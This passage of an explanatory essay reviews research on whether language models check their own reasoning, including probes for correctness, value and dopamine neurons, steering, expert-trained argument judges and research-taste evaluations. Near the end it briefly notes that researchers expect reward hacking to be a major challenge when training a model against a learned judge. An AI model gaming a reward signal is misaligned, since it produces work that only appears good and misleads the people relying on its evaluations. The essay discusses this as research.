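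Zheng, Lou and colleagues (2025), in *Critic-CoT*, found something similar with a model that does judge every step. They trained Llama-3-70B to mark each step of its finished solutions correct or incorrect, then rewrite the solution from the first incorrect step. On 500 MATH problems, the training raised accuracy from 50.4% to 57.6% with no checking at run time, though some of that gain may come from imitating GPT-4 Turbo, which supplied part of the training data. Checking and rewriting at run time added 0.2 points, or one problem. The step-by-step verdicts helped more when used to discard bad solutions before a majority vote among 512, raising accuracy from 65.4% to 68.4%.

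Kang's figures exclude any checking a model does before it answers. Long, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Verification Dilemma*, looked at whole chains from four reasoning models. In about a third of the steps, and sometimes more, the models commented on their own reasoning. For Qwen3-8B, 40% to 58% of these comments, or roughly one in six of all steps, were rechecks of an earlier result. Between 85% and 95% of the rechecks only confirmed the result.

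A check that finds a mistake one time in ten can still be worthwhile. If 1% of steps are wrong, even a perfect check of a randomly chosen step finds a mistake only 1% of the time. But many of the rechecks were unnecessary. Long and colleagues built a system that compares each new recheck with similar past ones and prompts the model to move on if those rarely found a mistake. This shortened the reasoning by up to 20.3% without lowering accuracy.

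Training can also make the checks more selective. *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners* (2026) reports that models trained to verify their own solutions needed far less text to solve a problem and got better at recovering from mistakes that researchers inserted partway through.

### Checks per chain

*ReasoningFlow* (Lee, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) has the most detailed count of how often models check their own reasoning. Language models divided 1,260 chains of thought into 247,700 steps, most of them single sentences, and labeled how each step related to earlier ones. On average, reasoning models checked something mid-reasoning 19.1 times per chain and rechecked the final answer 6.1 times. The average chain had about 197 steps, and reasoning models' chains tended to be longer, so these models made at most about one mid-reasoning check for every ten steps.

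Reasoning models therefore do considerably more than recheck their answers, but they don't come close to writing a verdict on every step. In the earlier calculation, checking every nine or ten steps was best for an error rate of 1% and a fixed amount of work per check. The models don't seem to follow such a rule. Under that rule, checks would be more frequent where errors are more common, but both Kang and Long found more rechecking on easier problems.

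The checks in mid-reasoning do help. When a model explicitly corrected an earlier step, the new version was more likely to be right than the original, and significantly more likely to be used in reaching the correct final answer. Lee and colleagues also found that most of the wrong steps in these chains played no part in the final answer, because the model had dropped them and continued from somewhere else. LeCun's formula assumes that any wrong step makes the final answer wrong, so it will greatly underestimate how often such a model reaches the right answer.

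These counts come from open models, whose chains researchers can read in full, and the strongest closed models may behave differently. The counts also miss any judgment that a model makes without writing it down. Early in its training on Countdown, Gandhi's Qwen model wrote remarks such as "8*35 is 280 which is too high". Later it stopped commenting and tried one expression after another until it found one that worked, though it still had to tell success from failure to know when to stop.

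## Signals inside the network that track whether reasoning is on course

A model that recognizes success without writing a judgement, as Gandhi's Qwen model did, must have some internal signal of success. If training produces such a signal and it works throughout a chain of thought, a language model may have learned something like Harth's thought assessor without anyone building one.

### Reading a signal and testing whether it matters

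At every layer, a transformer represents each token as a long list of numbers, called the hidden state. A probe is a small model that researchers train to predict some quantity from this list. To build one for correctness, they collect many answers, save the hidden state at the end of each, label each answer right or wrong, and fit a formula such as

p = σ(w · h + b)

Here *h* is the hidden state, *w* contains one weight for each number in *h*, *b* is a constant, and σ turns the result into a probability between 0 and 1. Training changes only *w* and *b*, not the language model.

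The usual score for a probe is the AUROC, the chance that it rates a randomly chosen right answer above a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect separation scores 1. A probe can score high without detecting anything about the reasoning. Suppose a model solves half of the problems 90% of the time and the other half 10% of the time. A probe that detects only which half a problem belongs to has an AUROC of 0.90.

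A probe may detect information about the reasoning that the rest of the network doesn't use. To find out whether the network uses it, researchers have to change the activations and see what the model does differently. They can set some activations to zero or add a chosen pattern to them, which is known as steering. These interventions give better evidence than a probe, but they can also mislead. The zeroed activations may serve another purpose, and adding a strong pattern can put the network into a state that never occurs naturally.

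### Whether an intermediate answer is right

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Models Know When They're Right*, probed six open reasoning models. They cut each chain of thought wherever the model changed course with a word such as "wait" or "alternatively". Another language model extracted the answer from each piece and compared it with the answer key. The probe's input was the hidden state of the last token in each piece.

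For a model with 8 billion parameters, the probe's AUROC was 0.84 on MATH problems but only 0.67 on logic puzzles. For a 32-billion-parameter model, it was over 0.9 on AIME, though that test had only 25 problems. The probe's probabilities were mostly well calibrated, so about 80% of the answers rated at 80% were right. But a probe trained on grade-school mathematics scored just 0.56 on the logic puzzles, which suggests it had not found a general sign of correctness.

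The signal also appeared before the model stated its answer. On MATH, a probe predicted whether the next answer would be right with 65% accuracy a tenth of the way through the reasoning, 69% halfway and 79% at the end. About 77% of this model's answers were right, but the researchers had weighted the training to discourage the probe from always predicting "right". One would expect an estimate of value to become more accurate in this way as the reasoning proceeds.

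Zhang and colleagues then stopped the model as soon as the probe's confidence in an answer passed a threshold. At a threshold of 0.85, the model wrote 24% fewer tokens and its accuracy was 88.2%, compared with 88.6% when it ran to the end, a difference of about two problems in 500. At 0.9, it wrote 19% fewer tokens with no loss of accuracy. Stopping after a fixed number of answers gave an accuracy of about 82.5%, compared with 87.4% when the probe was used with a similar amount of text.

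The researchers conclude that reasoning models "encode a notion of correctness yet fail to exploit it". The experiment supports the first claim better than the second. The model often keeps writing after its network contains a readable sign that it could stop. But it was trained on reasoning chains written by DeepSeek-R1, whose own training didn't reward stopping early, so it may not have learned to use the signal for stopping. It could still be using the signal to decide when to go back.

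In *On the Interplay between Backtracking and Latent Confidence Directions in Reasoning Models*, Cheng, Sodagar and colleagues (2026) tested that possibility by changing the activations. Their three 32-billion-parameter models proposed an answer about six to ten times per chain, although 84% to 89% of the chains contained only one distinct answer. At each proposal, the researchers had the model rate its confidence from 0 to 9. They then subtracted the average hidden state at low ratings from the average at high ratings to get a direction for confidence.

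Adding this direction right after a proposal made the model 22 to 34 percentage points less likely to continue with a word such as "wait" or "but", and subtracting it made such a word 36 to 42 points more likely. The researchers also steered the model continuously, starting at an answer in the middle of a chain. Steering toward more confidence shortened the rest of the chain by 1,323 tokens on average, and steering toward less confidence lengthened it by 2,511, with little effect on accuracy.

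A signal related to confidence can therefore control whether a model rechecks its answer. Cheng and colleagues caution that the models may not use it as much without steering. In unsteered runs, a stronger signal was associated with accepting the answer in two of the models but not in the third. Confidence also doesn't guarantee correctness. When steering toward confidence began with the first token, one model's accuracy on AIME fell from 80.8% to 75.8%, perhaps because it no longer reconsidered wrong early choices.

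### Value neurons and dopamine neurons

Xu, Yuksekgonul and Zou (2026), in *Sparse Reward Subsystem in Large Language Models*, looked for something closer to the critic of reinforcement learning, and so to Byrnes's valence signal. They wanted to know whether a few of the numbers in the hidden state contain the value V(s_t), the chance of a right final answer given the text up to point *t*. They also looked for the prediction error, the change in value from one point to the next:

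δ_t = γV(s_t) − V(s_{t−1})

The discount factor γ makes later rewards count for less, but in the value probe it is 0.99999, so close to 1 that it hardly matters. δ is then almost the same as the step's advantage, positive for a helpful paragraph and negative for a harmful one. Dopamine neurons in the brain respond similarly to rewards that are better or worse than expected, so the researchers use the terms "value neurons" and "dopamine neurons". A neuron here is one number in the hidden state, and they don't claim that it corresponds to a type of brain cell.

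They had a mathematical reason to look for such neurons. For an idealized optimal agent,

log π*(a | s) = [Q*(s, a) − V*(s)] / τ

where π* is the agent's policy and τ sets how random its choices are. The probability of an action thus depends on how much better the action is than the state's overall value. But adding the same amount to V* and every Q* leaves the policy unchanged, so an agent can choose well without representing V* itself. The researchers present the equation as motivation and not as proof.

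To find value neurons, they trained a probe, a small two-layer network, to predict value from the hidden state at one layer. Training minimized the sum of the squared prediction errors, which pushed each prediction to agree with the next and the last to agree with the actual result. They then ranked the inputs by the size of the probe's weights on them. After they removed the lowest-ranked 99%, the probe predicted about as well as before. In the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model used for the main interventions, the remaining 1% is about 36 of the 3,584 numbers in the hidden state.

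Before the model had written anything, the value neurons' forecasts were moderately good, with an average AUROC of 0.67 across four models and two tests. The models' stated confidence scored 0.52. But the length of the question alone scored 0.62, and for the smallest model it beat the value neurons on both tests. Much of this early signal may therefore reflect how hard the question looks. The AUROC was mostly above 0.8 at the end of a solution, when the probe could draw on the reasoning.

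Many of these neurons seem to be present before reinforcement learning. Xu and colleagues compared the Qwen base model with two versions trained with rewards based on their answers. Each trained version shared about 44% of its top 1% of neurons with the base model, compared with about 1% expected by chance.

For dopamine neurons, a second probe was trained to predict how much each paragraph changed the value, which was estimated with rollouts at every paragraph break. The probe was trained and tested only on paragraphs that changed the value by more than 0.3. The correlation between predicted and measured changes averaged 0.28 across the layers of the 7-billion-parameter model. With a threshold of 0.1, which included more ordinary steps, it was 0.15. In the published examples, one neuron's activation peaks when the model finds a key step and dips when it makes a mistake, but a few examples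 can't show how reliably this happens.

The second probe also worked as a process reward model. At each paragraph break, the system generated four continuations and kept the one with the highest predicted change. Three models averaged 72.3% on MATH this way, compared with 66.1% when the system chose at random. The comparison looks noisy, though, because random choice scored 77.3% for the 7-billion-parameter model and majority voting only 64.8%, when majority voting usually does better.

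### Silencing the value neurons

To test whether the network needs value neurons, the researchers set the top 1% of them to zero in one layer at a time. The table shows the 7-billion-parameter model's accuracy on 500 MATH problems, which was 75.2% before any change. The comparison groups are random neurons, neurons that a similar probe used to predict the next token, and neurons that a standard method called Wanda ranks as important.

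| Layer | Value neurons | Random neurons | Next-token neurons | Wanda |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 37.0% | 77.0% | 76.4% | 74.8% |
| 3 | 13.6% | 73.4% | 76.8% | 48.2% |
| 4 | 29.4% | 73.8% | 77.4% | 67.0% |
| 5 | 1.2% | 74.4% | 75.2% | 73.4% |
| Average | 20.3% | 74.6% | 76.4% | 65.8% |

The researchers also compared reasoning with factual recall by silencing the value neurons in layer 2. Accuracy fell from 93.0% to 52.8% on GSM8K and from 82.2% to 66.2% on ARC, a set of school science questions. On two tests of factual recall, accuracy rose from 42.6% to 46.2% on one and fell from 27.2% to 24.2% on the other. The researchers take this as a sign that the neurons may be specific to reward.

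Silencing these neurons in layer 5 clearly hurts the model's accuracy, but this doesn't show that they act as evaluators. A model that had lost only its ability to judge its steps should still solve the many problems it gets right on the first try. An accuracy of 1.2% suggests that the silencing also destroyed the model's ability to produce good steps.

Factual recall may have survived the damage because its answers are short. If the damage added a 0.25% chance of a fatal error at each token, it would cut accuracy by about half on a 300-token solution but by only about 1% on a five-token answer. Testing a long task that needs little judgement, such as copying a list, would help show whether length or the need for judgement explains the difference.

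Xu and colleagues call the interventions preliminary. Probes trained on different rollouts might select different neurons. The selected neurons might also overlap with those that have unusually large activations, in which case silencing them would disrupt the network for reasons unrelated to value. They tested four other groups of neurons and components known for extreme activations or outsized influence. Silencing these in layer 2 lowered accuracy on MATH by at most 9.4 points, compared with 38.2 for value neurons. This makes the second possibility less likely but doesn't rule it out.

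In another test, silencing the top 20% of value neurons in earlier layers of a larger model changed the peaks and dips of a dopamine neuron, while silencing random neurons mostly didn't. The researchers see this as a sign that value and dopamine neurons work together. But if silencing 1% of value neurons can ruin a model's reasoning, silencing 20% would probably disturb much else too. The researchers thank Nell Watson for a preregistered independent replication but don't report its results.

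### Three ways to fail

Subhnil, Belkhiter and colleagues (2026), in *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures*, used probes to look for more than whether an answer is wrong. A chain of reasoning can fail because the problem is beyond the model, because the model was unlucky, or because one step ruined a promising attempt. These failures call for different responses, but checking against an answer key shows only that the answer is wrong.

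The researchers distinguished them by sampling rollouts from many points along each wrong chain. For each point, they took the highest value at that point or any later one:

V*_t = the maximum of V(s_t), V(s_{t+1}), …, V(s_T)

If V* is 0.1 or less from the start, the failure is a capability gap. If it stays above 0.1 throughout, the failure is a near miss, and another attempt from almost any point in the reasoning might have worked. If it starts above 0.1 and drops to 0.1 or less partway through, the step where it drops is the fatal one.

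Suppose the value is 0.7 at the start and then 0.6, 0.05, 0.4, 0 and 0 after each of five steps. The chain seems to have failed after the second step, but the value rises to 0.4 after the third, so V* after the second step is 0.4. The fatal step is the fourth, because the value drops to 0 and stays there.

The main probe estimated how likely Qwen3 models with 4 and 8 billion parameters were to reach the right final answer. It missed a failure if it put the chance of a right answer at 50% or higher for a finished chain of reasoning that was wrong.

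| Type of failure | Missed, 4-billion-parameter model | Missed, 8-billion-parameter model |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gap | 72% | 80% |
| One fatal step | 71% | 81% |
| Near miss | 49% | 47% |

The high rates partly reflect the cutoff. Most chains were correct, so even a well-calibrated probe gave many high scores. A stricter cutoff would have caught more errors but also rejected more right answers. The cutoff doesn't explain, however, why the probe missed fatal steps more often than near misses. Difficulty, length and two other factors explained part of that difference, leaving a gap of 12.5 points in the larger model and 3.7 in the smaller one. One possible reason is that a chain can build consistently on a mistake and reach a wrong answer that looks settled.

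The probe's AUROC was 0.81 for both models. A classifier that used only eleven features of the text, such as how often the model verified or backtracked, scored 0.78 for the smaller model and 0.77 for the larger. Subhnil and colleagues had decided in advance to require an advantage of at least 0.05, so the probe failed their test. But adding its score to the text features improved predictions by 0.03 to 0.04, so the hidden states contained some information that those features missed.

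A different probe on the same hidden states, trained on the success rates of rollouts, ranked the failures in the opposite order. It tended to correctly rate chains with a fatal step below near misses. The two probes also differed in other ways, so the training labels may not explain the whole reversal. But what a probe fails to detect can evidently depend on how researchers trained it, and the network may still contain that information.

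### Why a signal can show that an answer is wrong but not where

Fatal steps usually came late in the chain, at a median of 70% of the way through for the smaller model and 75% for the larger. This made it possible to guess a fatal step's location from the chain's length alone, by always choosing a step a fixed fraction of the way through.

The researchers trained a probe to locate the fatal step from the finished chain. For the smaller model, its prediction was within two steps of the correct one 46.3% of the time, compared with 46.9% for the length rule. The probe didn't beat the rule in any of ten training runs. Averaging the predictions of five probes beat the rule by 2.6 points, but only under one of two training settings. For the larger model, the researchers tested one kind of probe, which scored 42.9%, compared with 50.3% for the rule.

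When a probe is trained on final answers, every step of a failed chain gets the same label, so the training data doesn't identify which step caused the failure. The probe can do well by giving a hard problem a low score from the first line onward, without detecting the step that went wrong.

The network may also produce a false step by the same process as a true one, leaving nothing unusual in the activations at that step. If the result later contradicts another, the activations may reflect the conflict without showing which step caused it.

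Under Subhnil's definition, whether a step is fatal depends on what follows, which makes fatal steps harder to detect for any probe that reads only the text so far. In the example, if the chain had not recovered after the first two steps, the second step would have been the fatal one. Even a perfect reading of the network at that point might not show whether the chain will recover. This difficulty can't explain the errors of the probe that read finished chains, because that probe had access to the later steps.

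Subhnil and colleagues leave open whether a better probe could find the fatal step. They used only 4 to 16 rollouts per point to locate fatal steps, and they suspect that errors in these labels hid part of what the probes learned. For about half of the chains, the hidden state they used for the final step came from an earlier one. In the larger model, the main probe's score was lower at the fatal step than at other steps in similar positions, so the hidden states may contain some information about where the failure happened. All the results come from one family of models working on hard mathematics.

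### Signals that don't repair the reasoning

In *Hidden Error Awareness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Yuan, Su and colleagues (2026) tried to use signs of failure inside ordinary Qwen models to fix the models' answers. In one comparison with the 3-billion-parameter version, a probe had an AUROC of 0.79 after the first step and 0.80 at the end of the chain, while a classifier that read the words of the first step scored 0.59. When asked for its confidence, the model rated its wrong solutions 4.55 out of 5 on average and its right ones 4.87.

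The signal was almost as good after one step as after the whole chain. Since many mistakes come later, it is probably in large part a forecast. In three of four ordinary models, wrong solutions had clearly higher error scores than right solutions to the same problem, so the signal wasn't only a measure of difficulty, though each comparison used only 13 to 24 problems. The researchers found no such difference in the one reasoning model they tested.

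None of the four interventions Yuan and colleagues tried helped much. Removing the error signal while the model wrote changed accuracy by between −6 and +4 points. When the probe chose among 12 solutions, the smaller model scored 62%, compared with 75% for a majority vote. Prompting a model to revise its wrong answers raised accuracy by only one point, even when the researchers used the answer key to identify them. Blending in hidden states from a correct solution lowered the smaller model's accuracy to zero. The researchers conclude that the signal is "diagnostic, not causal".

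That conclusion is too strong. If the signal alerts the model to a mistake, removing the signal would leave the mistake in place, so we shouldn't expect accuracy to rise. A better test would be whether the model corrects itself less often without the signal, but the researchers measured accuracy instead. Most of their models also had no training for long reasoning, so they may have rarely corrected themselves even with the signal intact.

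*ChainSearch* (Nwadike, Zuhri and colleagues, 2026) found a similar gap between reading and steering. The researchers trained a model with 3 million parameters on a version of Countdown in which the text marks every retreat to an earlier position. A program can determine exactly whether the target is still reachable from the numbers left, so the labels don't depend on rollouts. Probes could read both reachability and eventual success, with an AUROC of about 0.94 for eventual success by the end of a chain. But no direction the researchers found consistently improved the model's reasoning when used for steering, even when they optimized the direction for right answers.

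### A mechanism that checks answers

The clearest evidence that a network uses an internal verdict also comes from Countdown. In *The Geometry of Self-Verification in a Task-Specific Reasoning Model*, Lee, Sun and colleagues (2025) trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model with DeepSeek's recipe until it used the same format for every problem. The model wrote a series of attempts and marked each one "this works" or "not" followed by the target number. The researchers could therefore examine the network just before it gave each verdict.

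A probe could predict the verdict with over 90% accuracy at nearly every layer. Adding the probe's direction to the hidden state could make the model output the wrong verdict for both failed and successful attempts.

The researchers then looked for the parts of the network that compare an attempt with the target. They focused on attention heads, which carry information from earlier tokens to later ones, because the prompt contains the target number. When the model reached a correct answer, 33 of its 576 heads gave at least 10% of their attention to that number. Switching off all 33, or just three of them, made the model reject correct answers almost every time. It then kept trying indefinitely.

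Silencing value neurons could destroy the model's ability to solve problems at all. With the three heads switched off, the model still produced the right answer but failed to recognize it, as one would expect after the loss of an evaluator. These heads normally activate parts of later layers that make words such as "success" more likely. Switching off only those later parts made the model less certain but usually didn't change its verdict, so the check doesn't depend entirely on them.

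Similar heads had the same function in the base model before any reinforcement learning, though the three most important ones mattered less there. Training for right answers seems to have strengthened and concentrated an existing mechanism.

In a general reasoning model with 14 billion parameters, the researchers had to switch off 351 of 1,920 attention heads to get a similar effect, and the effect usually didn't last. The model would reject a right answer, then write "wait", check the sum again and accept it. Lee and colleagues suspect that a larger circuit is involved, and say that even in the small model they found critical components but not the whole mechanism. Checking is also unusually simple in Countdown, because the network only has to compare a result with a number in the prompt, while there is nothing similar to compare a line of a proof with.

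### What would show that a network evaluates its steps

A convincing test would compare two chains of reasoning that are identical up to one step, where one continues correctly and the other makes a mistake. Because the problem and the length would be the same, any difference in the signal at that step would have to come from the step itself. The signal should also differ before any later line reveals the mistake.

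The test would need more cases to distinguish validity from value. In the quadratic equation from the introduction, a validity check should flag the claim that x = 3 is the only solution, but not the step of multiplying both sides by 4.

Researchers would then have to intervene on the signal. Silencing it should make the model continue past mistakes that it would otherwise correct, without making it worse at writing correct steps. Triggering it after a correct step should make the model recheck that step unnecessarily.

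Lee's experiment meets the requirements for intervention quite well, but only for complete attempts in one game. Cheng's steering triggers and suppresses rechecks in larger models, but these are mostly rechecks of an answer the model has already reached. Xu's dopamine neurons come closest to evaluating individual steps, though they track value rather than validity and predict even large changes only weakly. Together, these experiments make it likely that some networks have learned to evaluate their finished answers and act on the result. None shows that a network internally checks the validity of each step, though the failures of particular probes don't rule out such a check.

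## Reasoning whose steps are hard to check

Researchers could train these probes because they had answers to label the reasoning with. Nearly every evaluator described so far also depends on a check, such as an answer key, the rules of chess or the Lean kernel. Harth's argument is strongest for reasoning that has no such check.

### From dependent steps to new concepts

In *≤10-year Timelines Remain Unlikely Despite DeepSeek and o3*, Harth divides sequential reasoning into three types, each contained in the one before.

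The broadest type is any reasoning whose steps depend on one another. For example, a chess player might reason that moving the knight to e2 is bad because it lets the opponent checkmate with the queen on g2. Anyone who knows the rules can confirm this by looking at the board.

A narrower type is reasoning whose steps are hard to verify. Harth includes learned heuristics here and thinks language models probably use them to play chess. For example, a player may sense that one quiet move is better than another without being able to prove it.

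The narrowest type is making new concepts, which is hard to verify because nobody can prove that a new category will be useful. Harth gives a borderline example from the seven-card puzzle, where models labeled the cards in a way that separated those with equal neighbors from those with different ones. The labels created a new category of a sort, but the models had seen the same technique millions of times in training, so he isn't sure it counts.

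Concepts matter because they leave steps implicit. Harth thinks people are bad at long chains of explicit reasoning, yet their work relies on the hundreds or thousands of steps that went into building their concepts. An argument with 500 steps, each with a 1% chance of a fatal mistake, succeeds about 0.7% of the time. If ten sound concepts each replace 50 of those steps, leaving ten steps with the same 1% risk, the argument succeeds about 90% of the time.

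Harth illustrates this with a short proof by GPT-4o about abelian groups, which are collections of things that can be combined in any order, as numbers can in addition. He thinks 99% of the work behind the proof had already gone into concepts the model got from its training data.

Byrnes made a similar point in a comment on the post. A person learns addition, then multiplication, then the distributive law, then modular arithmetic, and each idea relies on the ones before. Language models can use all of these, but Byrnes argues that people developed the ideas and handed them to the models "on a silver platter". He doubts that language models could have developed them on their own, and expects that building up concepts this way would require a fundamentally new kind of AI. Harth agrees that making concepts may be a different and harder skill, but thinks progress on ordinary sequential reasoning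 still matters.

Byrnes compares a model with humanity over thousands of years. An individual mathematician also inherits nearly all the concepts of mathematics, and does well to add one useful concept. A fairer test would be whether a model can add one too.

### Why the usual checks don't help

Outcome rewards and rollouts work only if someone can tell whether the final result is good. A proof assistant can check only formal claims, and voting works only when good answers match. The commenter who expected training to produce a thought assessor also assumed that developers can tell which answers are correct.

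A step can be hard to check because feedback comes late. Engineers can speed up the training of a large model by letting parts of the computation run out of step, but this may make the model worse, and only expensive experiments can show by how much. Late feedback is also scarce. In the earlier calculation, detecting a difference of 4.5 percentage points in the success rate took about a thousand results of each kind, which would take a team 38 years to collect at one result a week.

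Experts sometimes disagree even when they have all the relevant material. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) asked AI safety researchers to rate research proposals. When the researchers worked separately, their preferences between proposals agreed only about 53% of the time, compared with about 50% for guessing. Some disagreed about whether a technique would work, while others had misread a proposal. After they talked in pairs, agreement rose to 68%, counting only strongly confident preferences.

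Harth's own test ran into this difficulty. He asked DeepSeek's model which of two interpretations of quantum mechanics takes the shorter program to describe, and considered its answer nonsense. A commenter thought the answer was superficial but reasonable. The two, neither a physicist, then argued at length about the right answer without settling it.

Other steps are choices of direction and make no claim. "Let us study how local newspapers affect elections" is neither true nor false, and the same goes for a definition, such as calling a number prime if it has exactly two divisors. In Lee and Hockenmaier's terms, such a step has utility, but there is nothing in it for a validity check to test. Its utility also depends on who takes it, since a question that is fruitful for one research group may be hopeless for another.

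A new concept usually combines all of these difficulties. It is a choice, its benefits appear slowly, and experts often disagree about it in the meantime. In mathematics, a program could partly check a new definition by measuring how much it shortens existing proofs. But that would favor concepts that simplify known results over those that lead to new ones.

The lack of a check is already a practical problem for AI systems that do research. Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026), in *Autonomous Research Agents*, argue that a discovery is trustworthy when a verifier, rather than the model's own judgment, decides what counts. They examined 24 working systems, nine of them designed to run the whole research loop without a person. Seven of the nine only reran procedures mechanically, and one had no outside check of its developers' claims. The ninth had an externally validated check inside the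 loop, but it was built before language-model agents existed.

Physical experiments help, but someone still has to interpret the results. A robotic laboratory called A-Lab made dozens of inorganic compounds, and other scientists later questioned whether it had identified them correctly.

### Training a judge on expert ratings

People have no answer key for philosophy or research strategy, but they can often recognize a bad argument. For example, a reader can see that an objection misses the point without knowing whether the original position is true. *Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2026) presents LMCA, a dataset that relies on this ability. It contains 560 texts that take positions on topics such as philosophy, decision theory and AI risk, along with 1,461 arguments against them. Experts rated the quality of each argument.

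Emery Cooper, one of the researchers, rated nearly all of the arguments. For about 50 of them, four to six people gave independent ratings and then spent seven to eight hours discussing them. The experts agreed with each other considerably more than models agreed with them.

*Training a Conceptual Reasoning Judge* set out to turn these ratings into an evaluator. For *Training a Conceptual Reasoning Judge* (2026), researchers asked Qwen 3.6-27B, an open model with 27 billion parameters, to rate each argument with a single digit from 0 to 9. Instead of taking the digit it was most likely to write, they averaged over all ten:

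rating = 0 × p(0) + 1 × p(1) + … + 9 × p(9)

Here p(k) is the probability the model gives to digit *k*. Computing the rating takes one forward pass and no sampling, so it is the same every time.

The method also makes training easier. To train a model to reason well about arguments, the researchers would have needed experts to write out examples of good reasoning, which is far more work than giving a rating. Instead, they trained the model to put most of its probability on the expert's rating and some on neighboring digits. If they had trained only the average to match the expert's rating, the model could have expressed a 4.5 by splitting its probability evenly between 0 and 9.

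The main measure was a weighted rate of ranking two arguments in the wrong order. Before any training, the researchers compared quick ratings with ratings that followed a chain of thought:

| Judge | Error, rating at once | Error, reasoning first |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.6-27B, untrained | 0.108 | 0.100 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.065 | 0.050 |

Reasoning before rating reduced Qwen's error by only about 8% and Opus's by 23%. Opus's quick ratings are an approximation, averaged over eight samples with extended thinking switched off. A fast judgment made before any deliberation resembles Byrnes's valence more than Harth's slow, conscious assessment, and here it accounted for most of the models' accuracy.

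Training closed about half of the gap between Qwen and Opus 4.8 on arguments Qwen had not seen, and often brought Qwen level with Claude Sonnet 4.5. The researchers also stopped training too early. On one of their five splits of the data, Qwen's error fell from 0.111 to 0.076 with the standard amount of training, and to 0.053 with four times as many passes, even though there were only 262 training arguments.

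Most of the gain came from recognizing bad arguments. One test set contained 58 arguments by language models that the expert considered nearly worthless. Before training, Qwen gave 29% of them a score of at least 0.9 out of 1, along with 10% of 42 equally bad arguments by people. After training, it scored none of the worthless arguments that high. The improvement persisted when the researchers reworded the arguments, so Qwen had learned more than to distrust particular phrases, but it could still be using another superficial feature that rewording doesn't change.

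Since one person supplied most of the ratings, the judge may have learned partly to predict that person's views. The agreement among experts makes this less of a worry on the arguments they rated together. A harder test would be to train another model to write arguments that the judge rates highly. The researchers expect reward hacking to be a major challenge in that test, as it was for the learned step scorers that DeepSeek avoided. The judge rates only whole arguments, so it doesn't identify the step where an argument goes wrong.

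Cooper and colleagues use another kind of check that needs no expert. They ask one copy of a model how likely a claim is, and another copy how likely it is that this claim and a second one are both true. If the answers are 30% and 40%, at least one must be wrong, because two claims can't both be true more often than one of them is. A program can detect this without any information about the subject. Passing the check proves little, since a model's answers can be consistent with each other and still be wrong.

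Their overall index combines LMCA with this consistency test and a set of questions on decision theory. Claude Opus 5 had the highest score in August 2026, at 73.6. The highest realistic score is about 91, because human ratings are noisy enough that even a perfect judge would score only about 85 on LMCA, which counts for 60% of the index (0.6 × 85 + 0.4 × 100 = 91).

### Choosing experiments

Choices of direction are easier to evaluate if someone can follow each one and see where it leads. Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) did this for AI research in *TasteVal*. They gave models eight open-ended problems, such as selecting training data or making a model resistant to hostile prompts. The model being tested proposed experiments and interpreted the results, while a second model wrote and ran all the code, which separated the choice of experiments from programming skill.

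Each attempt could use 40 hours of computation on one AI chip. The researchers recruited 24 human experts, who worked with the same coding model but had no AI help in designing experiments. The researchers used the best expert attempt on each problem as the standard. If the expert needed 40 hours to reach a score that the model reached in 20, the model's compute multiplier was 2.

Claude Opus 5.5 had an average multiplier of 2.3 (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37) and cost about a thirtieth as much as the experts. The multiplier of the leading models had doubled about every three months since December 2025. Their final scores relative to the experts' doubled only about every 14.6 months, with no acceleration. Models have therefore improved more at reaching a good result quickly than at finding a better one.

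Choosing an experiment means choosing a direction rather than making a claim, so language models must be able to make some choices of direction. But Jaffe and Sherburn deliberately made their problems easy to verify, with feedback fast enough that a model could replace a poor experiment within hours. They also chose the problems themselves, and that choice is often the hardest part of research to evaluate.

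Outside that setting, the results are mixed. Hall and Myers (2026), in *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?*, compared models with the published work of a leading political scientist. The newest models designed better studies but mostly failed to pick better questions. That fits the idea that models do well once someone has set the goal.

*IdeaTaste* (2026) found nearly the reverse. Six models read the research literature up to 2025 and wrote more than 90,000 proposals, which the researchers compared with work published in the same fields in 2026. The proposals matched the broad directions researchers took but fell far behind on concrete approaches. But this method measures how well a model predicts what other researchers will do, so it would give a low score to a brilliant proposal that nobody pursued in 2026, or to a better way of doing a study that somebody did badly.

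### Very large tasks with a cheap check

The contrast between work that a model can check and work that it can't is sharpest in software. *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, published in 2026 by the AI safety organization Redwood Research, estimates models' time horizon on software tasks, which is the length of task, in human working time, that a model has a 50% chance of completing. For tasks that are easy to check and need few new ideas, the estimate as of March 2026 was between a month and several years.

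That is about 20 times as long as on the standard test suite of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. The Redwood researcher had expected it to be about four times as long, and attributes most of the gap to the type of task.

On such a task, the model writes a set of tests and then keeps changing the program until more of them pass. It often makes poor decisions, but the tests expose many of them and it can try again. Several copies of the model can write tests separately, so a mistake in the tests is less likely to ruin the project. This is the recovery model from the earlier arithmetic, with a high chance of repairing each error.

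The Redwood researcher tried this on two projects that would take people 3 to 30 years of work. The system completed what looked like 3 to 12 months' worth, though the code was of low quality. On a hard AI research problem that was also easy to check, it made only a few days' progress, or a little more than a week's. The model had trouble finding good ideas and deciding which ones to pursue, and it spent most of its time on small adjustments. So even with a reliable check on results, a system still needs judgment when there are too many things to try.

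The researcher describes three levels of difficulty:

| Who can check the work | Example | How models do |
|---|---|---|
| The model, while it works | A program with a good set of tests | Best |
| Developers, in training or evaluation, but not the model | A problem with a hidden answer key | Much worse |
| Nobody, without great effort | A choice of research strategy | Somewhat worse again |

The examples are illustrations, but the ranking and the relative size of the gaps come from Redwood Research. If the estimate is right, a check that the model can use while it works makes more difference than one available only in training, which supports the weak version of the claim that reasoning needs an evaluator. But the estimate is one person's impression, based partly on projects that the post doesn't identify.

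In work that was harder to check, the main obstacle was that models made somewhat bad choices or judged something to be good when it wasn't. The researcher partly compensated by having them do projects far more thoroughly than necessary. The models' judgment was improving, but substantially more slowly than their general ability to carry out tasks.

### Whether skill carries over

Developers can train models directly on mathematics and programming, where checking is easy. If the resulting skill carries over to philosophy and research strategy, the lack of an evaluator in those fields matters much less.

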